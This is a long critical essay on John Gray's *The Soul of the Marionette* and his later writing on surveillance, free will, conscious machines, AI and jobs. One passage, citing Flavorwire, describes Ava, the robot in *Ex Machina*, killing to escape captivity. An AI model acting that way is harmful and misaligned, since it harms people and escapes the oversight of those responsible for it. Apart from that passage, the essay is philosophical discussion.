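Gray thinks that people who believe in worldwide conspiracies want the same comfort. A review of Tom McCarthy's novel *Satin Island* in The New York Review of Books quotes Gray's remark that such theories pay "a backhanded compliment to human rationality". Even a wicked secret ruler would at least mean that history was following someone's plan. The reviewer adds that anyone who has served on a committee knows how hard it is to get agreement on the most innocent matters.

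Real conspiracies happen, though, and Dick's cosmic conspiracy has one, Watergate, at its centre. He took the exposure of Nixon's government as a sign that God was intervening. A security guard caught the burglars after they left tape on a door latch, and Nixon's own recordings helped force him to resign. These mistakes support Gray's low opinion of conspirators.

Gray turns from imagined rulers to real monitoring, and he explains its growth without assuming a master plan. In his account, people in close communities constantly watch one another. Modern individualists dislike this and move away, and the old informal controls stop working among mobile strangers. The American Conservative quotes his conclusion that "near-ubiquitous technological monitoring is a consequence of the decline of cohesive societies".

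This explanation fits police cameras better than loyalty cards. Supermarkets record what customers buy in order to sell them more, not to replace the scrutiny of village neighbours. The timing also fits poorly, because millions of Europeans had left their villages for cities by 1900, long before anyone could track them cheaply. And surveillance by the state can work together with surveillance by neighbours. The East German secret police relied heavily on neighbours, colleagues and sometimes spouses. Gray has found one reason why people tolerate monitoring, but profit and falling costs probably explain more of its growth.

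For Gray, the result is a universal Panopticon. Jeremy Bentham's prison design placed the cells in a ring around a central tower and hid the inspector from the prisoners, so they would have to behave as if he were always watching. Gray warns against assuming that the inmates of the modern version want to get out. They may fear having to leave more than anything else, and some of the dangers outside are real, including war, random violence and cyber-attacks.

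He finds a similar dependence in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live underground in separate cells, talk through screens and eventually worship the Machine that supplies everything they need. The authorities punish offenders with "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface, which everyone assumes is fatal.

In Forster's story, a governing Central Committee announces each change, but he says that its members no more cause the changes than kings once caused wars. They too give way to a pressure whose source nobody knows, so the story comes close to showing puppets without a puppeteer. The ending is less helpful to Gray. The Machine breaks down and kills the people who depend on it, but Kuno, the story's rebel, has seen others living on the surface. The inmates' fear of release was therefore partly mistaken, though sincere.

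Boredom also helps to keep people inside. The French Marxist Guy Debord (1931–94) argued that the media surround people with a false picture of the world, which he called the spectacle. Thomas R. Morgan (2023), reviewing Gray's book for Philosophy Now, describes this as a semi-prophetic conspiracy theory about pacifying the masses, and notes that Gray accepts it only up to a point. Gray rejects Debord's Marxism but thinks he was ahead of his time on celebrity. Debord saw that "media status" had become more important than anything a person could do, and that people who had it could carry it into any other field. Callahan cites a public quarrel in 2015 between Elton John and two fashion designers about the proper form of the family. In Gray's account, the chance of brief fame reconciles everyone else to dull lives in which work no longer gives them much meaning.

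### Does using a service mean consenting to surveillance?

In 2015 Gray reworked Andy Warhol's promise of fifteen minutes of fame for everyone, telling VICE that nobody could now expect "15 minutes of anonymity". Anyone who managed it, he said, would probably become the most hunted person in the world. Almost every phone call and purchase leaves a record. He expected privacy to become a luxury that a small elite might secure by encrypting parts of their lives. He had read that the worst fate was to be famous and poor, with no lawyers or bodyguards to keep the public away.

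Gray had little sympathy for people who complained about spying, and said he "can't take them all that seriously". He thought they enjoy life online too much to give it up. His interviewer objected that people of her generation need Twitter and Facebook to compete for jobs. Gray said she was "absolutely right", and compared her generation to people who pay for cosmetic surgery to stay in their professions. But he asked whether they really had to take part so fully, and how the job market explained selfies on Instagram.

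That is a reasonable question about selfies, but it doesn't justify the conclusion about spying. A woman who posts a holiday photograph has chosen to show it to her friends. She hasn't agreed to let an advertiser record where she goes, or made her phone bill public. Gray partly admits this when he says that people who use social media can't control what happens to their words. His prediction that privacy will become a luxury also counts against him, because people will pay a high price for privacy only if they want it.

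In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, published in the same year as Gray's book, Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper reported that more than half of the American adults they surveyed wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. The researchers called this resignation, and it would look like consent to anyone who only counted users. A survey can't show how much people would pay or give up for privacy. But in 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and most people who saw the question refused. They could refuse and still keep the app, a choice that Gray's argument leaves out.

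### The man in the tower

Rick Searle makes a broader complaint in Utopia or Dystopia's *John Gray and the Puppets of Gloom*. He says the marionette's freedom looks attractive only to someone who forgets "the dictatorship of the puppeteer", and that Gray should have said so. Searle thinks we are entering a golden age of puppetry, in which people operate drones and other half-independent machines. He argues that Gray loses sight of the people behind such machines, and so hides the political and economic questions and our chance of influencing how the technology develops. Searle thinks nobody can know whether moral progress will continue, so he is not defending steady progress.

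Gray's image of the Panopticon supports Searle. Bentham's prison could run for an afternoon with nobody in the tower, since the prisoners couldn't tell, and to that extent no one needs to be in control. But someone has to build the tower and decide who may enter it. Bentham himself spent years trying to get a government contract to run the prison for profit. The companies that hold today's records may be as quarrelsome and short-sighted as Gray thinks all human beings are, but they can still decide what to collect and whom to sell it to, and legislators can forbid some of it.

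Gray is probably right that nobody controls the whole system, but many people control parts of it, and some control very large parts. He made a similar point about transhumanists in his 2024 essay on magic, and Searle wanted him to say something close to this about surveillance.

### No way out of the Machine

Gray returned to the subject in October 2025, when he reviewed *Against the Machine* by Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental activist who farms in the west of Ireland and has converted to Orthodox Christianity. In *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth*, Gray (2025) agrees with much of the book's diagnosis. In this account, we spend more and more of our lives dealing with machines, algorithms regulate what we watch, hear and buy, and whatever is still human survives in the gaps of "a vast inhuman mechanism".

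Gray quotes a prediction by the American historian Lewis Mumford that a "dominant minority" would build an all-enveloping structure and turn people into passive, machine-conditioned animals. Gray says that such a world has been coming into being, but he says little about the minority that Mumford expected to build it.

Gray disagrees with Kingsnorth about what would happen if the Machine stopped. Kingsnorth seems to hope for a breakdown and a healthier life after it. Gray points to the Russian civil war, when transport failed, the economy broke up into local ones and about ten million people died, some eight million of them from famine and epidemics. The Bolsheviks won partly because they promised to end the anarchy. Eight billion people now depend on the global system, and Gray thinks most would probably die without it. Hungry city dwellers would plunder the smallholdings, warlords would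 fight over what was left, and eventually a tyranny would rebuild the factories.

Countries can't opt out either. Japan industrialised after American warships arrived in 1853, and it sank much of a Russian fleet in 1905. Tibet stayed isolated, and China invaded it in 1950. In his 2015 book, Gray sympathised somewhat with people who give up on politics and turn inward. Ten years later he writes that "Isolation is no refuge from the Machine". A Stoic might answer that turning inward doesn't require a smallholding, but he would still need food.

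Gray even sees some use for the Machine. If there were peace, which he doubts, nuclear power could replace fossil fuels, and people could defend coasts and return much of the land to wilderness. He takes this from Lovelock, who proposed using advanced technology for a "sustainable retreat" from human domination of the earth. Lovelock saw technology as part of nature's evolution, and Gray adds that cities are as much a part of the planet's ecology as beehives are.

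This makes it easier to live with the Machine, but harder to hold anyone responsible for it. Unlike bees, the people who run a phone company draft contracts and choose what to record about others.

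## Could a puppet or a thinking machine be freer than a person?

Gray also considers machines that might one day think for themselves. His main argument about them comes from Giacomo Leopardi (1798–1837), an Italian poet whose notebook, the *Zibaldone*, contains some 4,500 pages of philosophy and philology. Leopardi thought the only reason people deny that matter can think is that they can't imagine it. He argued that human beings are matter and they think, so matter can think.

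In *Thinking Matter*, Pellecchia stresses how much Leopardi's understanding of nature owes to John Locke. Locke argued in the seventeenth century that an all-powerful God could have given matter the power of thought, and that nobody could prove he hadn't. Leopardi dropped God from the argument and claimed much less cautiously that matter can think.

If the premises are true, being material doesn't stop a thing from thinking, so nobody can rule out a thinking machine merely because it is made of metal and silicon. But this doesn't show that any particular machine thinks. Publishers Weekly summarises Gray as saying that all matter thinks and that machines, being matter, are or will be self-aware. Gray invites this reading when he describes matter in Leopardi's philosophy as intelligent, but the argument from human beings supports only the claim that some matter can think.

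Anyone who believes in immaterial souls will reject the first premise. Gray can't insist on it either, because he holds that no advance in science will show "whether materialism is true or false" (quoted in The American Conservative). His argument is for people who are already materialists, and its conclusion is that they can't treat the mind as unique to humans.

Gray adds that consciousness comes in degrees. According to Law & Liberty, he gives dolphins and chimpanzees as examples of self-aware animals, and he answers the objection that they don't fully understand their own consciousness by saying that people don't either. He thinks only a habit left over from monotheism makes us suppose that we are special in this respect. In the book he is willing to find some self-awareness in plants, jellyfish and worms. Chimpanzees are a good example, but they don't show that jellyfish are self-aware,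 because something that comes in degrees can also be completely absent.

### A soul by accident

Gray explained to VICE how a machine might come to have a mind. He assumes that a partly random process produced human beings, who then build robots with no awareness. Flaws appear, and through them the robots develop "what in traditional parlance we call a 'soul'", by which he means self-awareness and "the sensation of choice". Nobody could control this process, and Gray is glad of that. He calls the flaws a "saving grace" because they would bring back the imperfections that he cherishes and Silicon Valley wants to remove.

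Gray doesn't say how a flaw would do this. Most faults in machines stop them working, as when bad memory crashes a laptop. Most mutations in living things are also useless or harmful, and natural selection took billions of years to build minds from the few that helped. Gray's robots would need a similar process to preserve the useful flaws, but he doesn't describe one.

If it did happen, the robot would lose the puppet's peculiar advantage. A puppet "cannot know it is unfree", according to the extract published as Macmillan's *The Faith of Puppets*. It can't know that it is free either, and neither can any machine without awareness, however clever. In Utopia or Dystopia, Searle borrows the historian Yuval Harari's phrase "decoupling of intelligence from consciousness" and points out that machines already beat us at chess without being conscious. A chess program never spoils a move through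 vanity or nerves, so it has something like the ease of Kleist's marionette, but it isn't conscious and can't enjoy that ease.

Gray expects a self-aware machine to be as troubled as we are. "Being divided from yourself goes with being self-aware", he writes, and he takes this to be the truth in the story of the Fall. Flavorwire's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Freer Than Us?* applies his view to Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina*, who kills to escape from captivity. On the reviewer's reading, such a robot could at most have the sensation of choice and the belief that it was free, and its freedom would be as limited as ours.

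This fits badly with what Gray says about animals. He thinks dolphins are self-aware, but in a passage Flavorwire quotes, he says humans are the only animals that pursue their desires while cursing them as evil. So by his own account, a creature can be self-aware without inner conflict. A machine might be like a dolphin in this way, and if inner freedom means having no inner conflict, it would be freer than we are. Gray could answer that dolphins are less self-aware than humans and that only human self-awareness brings conflict. He may be right, but he would be guessing about minds in general from a single species.

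Callahan also points out that Gray says humans know too little about themselves to create a higher version of themselves, but later announces a coming age of artificial intelligence. Callahan calls these views at odds "on the surface" and doesn't discuss the conflict further.

One way to reconcile them is to say that fashioning something means designing it, whereas a soul that enters a robot through a fault is an accident. Recent AI gives this reply some support. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, quotes the writer James Barrat as saying that nobody planned many of the skills of GPT-3 and GPT-4, including programming. But these skills weren't flaws, and the developers had worked hard to make the models more capable. They chose the data and the training method but not each ability that resulted, so it is hard to separate design from accident.

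The reply also weakens Gray's position, because if minds can arise by accident, better minds can too, and he has no reason to be sure that machines will repeat our faults. He would do better to avoid the contradiction by saying that a more capable creature isn't necessarily a higher one. A machine could diagnose cancer better than any doctor and still be as deluded as its makers.

### Redundant people

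Machines could put people out of work without having souls. Gray told VICE in 2015 that machines better than humans at medical diagnosis would become very common, and that technology would deplete whole careers within ten or twenty years. In the book, he discusses reality show contestants, who have nothing to do except complete staged challenges and react to one another. He suggests that most people may live like this if the economy needs them only as consumers.

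His interviewer raised the usual reply, that new technologies create new jobs. Gray said that the prophets of technology contradict themselves when they claim both that nothing like this has happened before and that things have always worked out. The past is a poor guide to an unprecedented change, which may leave the majority of the species behind. If the change has precedents, there is little reason to expect it to transform everything. This is a good argument against people who make both claims, but it doesn't apply to an economist who thinks AI is an ordinary invention, like the tractor.

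Gray also wrote that the only rational course in the long run would be to rebuild the remaining humans to be more like machines. He told VICE that this was "partly ironic", but didn't say which part was serious. He was following Silicon Valley's reasoning that life would be "a hell of a lot easier if humans were machines". In his own view, we are already machines, though fortunately faulty ones, and rebuilding us would remove the faults he likes.

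The early evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. On consciousness, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that, about a fifth of the time, the model Claude Opus 4.1 could detect and name a concept he had planted in its internal workings. He didn't take this as proof that it feels anything. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (2026), Gray mentions AI agents that founded a religion on Moltbook, an internet forum created for them. But programs that have learned from human writing might well produce a religion whether or not they believed in anything.

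In Utopia or Dystopia, Searle objects that Gray treats the outcome as fixed. He says Gray accepts the prediction of Kurzweil's followers that machines will supplant us, and adds only that the machines will have our moral flaws. Searle regards these predictions as a political project that people could oppose or redirect. He thinks readers who followed Gray into retreat would speed up the decline Gray expects.

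One of Gray's examples supports Searle. In August 2023 he called the Hollywood actors' and writers' strike the first response to waves of job losses that might reach tens of millions. The writers went back to work the next month with a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. The contract covers a single trade with a strong union, but how machines affect a profession evidently depends partly on bargaining.

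### What freedom is left

Gray does leave human beings some freedom. He describes freedom between people as "the practice of mutual non-interference", a rare skill that they learn slowly and forget quickly. In a second interview with VICE in 2015, he gave the example of torture. He said that the ban on torture was a real advance that began in Europe a couple of centuries ago, but that the United States had since gone back to torturing prisoners. He thought that within five to ten years a presidential candidate might promise to legitimise waterboarding, and win. Donald Trump promised to bring waterboarding back and won in November 2016, though he didn't restore it in office.

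Since people lose this skill so easily, Gray concludes that only the freedom they find within themselves can be secure. Law & Liberty asks why a government that allows even inner freedom isn't an illusion too. Torture shows the difficulty, because the torturer tries to break the prisoner's mind as well as his body. A few exceptional prisoners may hold out, but most people's inner freedom depends on others upholding the ban on torture.

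Gray ends the book with advice on how to live. Colin Feltham (2016), reviewing it in *Self & Society*, suggests that the practical message, if there is one, is to "be content to let meaning come and go". Gray also recommends accepting "the fact of unknowing". He distrusts the search for meaning partly because people kill for it. Bromwich replies that suicide bombers want a transcendent meaning, with an afterlife worth more than life on earth, and that the rest of us can try to make sense of our lives without sharing their error. Bromwich seems right, and Gray's advice is more convincing as a warning against one grand purpose than against purposes in general.

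The title of Part Three, "Freedom for Über-Marionettes", uses a word from the theatre. The British designer Edward Gordon Craig wanted a super-puppet as his ideal performer. According to UNIMA, the international puppetry association, he could get the unity of style he wanted only from a figure he could control, not from a wilful human being. Gray seems to reverse the idea, since his über-marionettes are most naturally read as ourselves, puppets that have become self-aware and have no director. The prefix may also be a joke about Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, a figure Gray finds absurd because it was supposed to give history a meaning by force of will. Gray's super-puppet has no such powers, and it gives up the hope of becoming an "unfaltering puppet" and makes its way in what he calls the "stumbling human world".

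Several reviewers doubt that this advice is coherent. Callahan asks why, if we are free to choose our attitude to being marionettes, we aren't free to make other choices. He adds that perhaps some unknown puppeteer made Gray write the book. Jack Hanson, in Full Stop, wonders what biological determinists make of the desire to explain or argue. He imagines Gray answering that he writes because he isn't free to stop. Morgan says that turning to freedom from choice must itself require a choice.

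Hanson's question is the easiest to answer. Arguments can be among the causes that change people's minds, so even a strict determinist has a reason to offer them. Callahan's question is harder. The Stoics held that our judgements are in our power and most other things are not, which would explain why we can choose an attitude and little else. Gray can't easily use this answer, because he says we have no clear insight into what moves us, and our attitudes may have hidden causes just as our careers do. Bottum pictures Gray crawling through Seneca's door like an infant, because Gray doesn't think we can will ourselves to walk.

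Gray comes closest to replying in the second VICE interview, where he takes from John Keats the idea of "negative capability", the ability to live with doubt and mystery, and says, "That's freedom." In his view, people must act on what they care about without knowing what will happen. They might resist, vote or leave the country. He denies being a fatalist in the vulgar sense and says, following Freud, that we can and should defy fate, though we may not overcome it. This is more active than the "quietism" that Prospect finds in the book. It also gives Callahan most of what he asked for, since a person who can vote or emigrate is choosing much more than an attitude.

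Bromwich finds the ending odd for a different reason. Most of the book suggests that we are machine-like creatures, but by the last page Gray has dropped the puppets and the demiurge and settles for a "good enough" world and the burden of choice. He can avoid outright contradiction by treating the wish to escape from choice as other people's fantasy. But he has changed the meaning of inner freedom from the absence of inner conflict, which the Stoic sage achieves, to learning to live with that conflict. A puppet couldn't do this because it has no doubts, but a self-aware machine perhaps could, and it would then be about as free as we are.

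### Gray on AI since 2023

In August 2023 Gray published *The human era is ending*, a review of a new edition of Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Much of the review continues the argument of *The Soul of the Marionette* (2015). If our minds evolved in the material world, he says, matter can be self-aware, and a mind in a machine is no more mysterious than one in a cat. He still finds religion in secular hopes and fears, and calls the expectation of a single godlike intelligence a relic of monotheism. He thinks we could instead get rival AI systems, more like Homer's warring gods, that might wreck one another.

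He also still thinks that nobody is in charge. Gray argues that humanity can't take control of AI because humanity doesn't exist as a collective agent. He is right that no such agent exists, but governments can act without one. In 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and most of those chemicals have since gone out of use. AI is a harder case because governments hope it will help them win wars.

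Gray's mood has changed more than his argument. In 2015 he looked forward, almost fondly, to flawed humanoids who would be like us. In 2023 he worried that people would become less human as they gave up troublesome relationships for cyber-companions and "frictionless friendship". He also said that our only unique attribute is arguably "a sense of the absurd", whereas the book had named inner conflict. He finished with a list of fleeting experiences we would lose, ending with "tears in the rain". The phrase echoes *Blade Runner*, where a dying artificial man uses almost the same words about his own memories, so it fits Gray's earlier hope for humanlike machines better than his later fears.

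Gray's April 2026 essay reviews Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Gray writes that human intelligence is losing its scarcity value, and tells readers to think twice about becoming translators, solicitors or university lecturers. He expects mass poverty among the "knowledge classes" and a new revolutionary politics. In 2015 he told VICE that a humanities education might help people move nimbly from one dying trade to another, but he doesn't repeat that advice in the essay.

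He has also stopped arguing that flaws would give machines a soul. He now says that their evolution isn't exactly Darwinian, because models improve step by step, organise themselves and teach one another. To those who say that feeling requires a living body, he replies that the octopus surely has an inner life in a body very unlike ours, and that robots will soon acquire feelings from their sensors. The octopus does show that a mind doesn't need a human body, but it is alive and has about half a billion neurons, so it doesn't show that a machine could feel. Having sensors is also weak evidence of feeling, since a thermostat has one.

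Gray is more persuasive when he argues that machines can't settle disagreements about values. Hassabis and his colleagues hoped that AI would solve problems too complex for human brains, such as how to stabilise capitalism after 2008, but Gray points out that many socialists and environmentalists didn't want to stabilise it. A rise in divorce may be a sign of family breakdown or of women's greater power, and we can't settle which with any amount of intelligence, because "conflicts of values are not technically soluble problems". If so, AI can't make politics redundant, which is close to what Searle had been saying.

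Gray concludes that AI is "dissolving the modern myth of human autonomy". AI may well show that people have less control over technology than they supposed. But a translator who loses her living to a machine has less say over her life than before, so she must have had some autonomy before.

Gray shows none of his old sympathy for turning inward here. He praises Hassabis for staying in the race to build AI, because there is "more dignity in being a player" than in vainly trying to leave the game. He says there is no "we" that could halt the process, but a few paragraphs later he says the question is whether "we can learn how to coexist with it". Coexistence would presumably require some of the same agreement among people as halting the process would.
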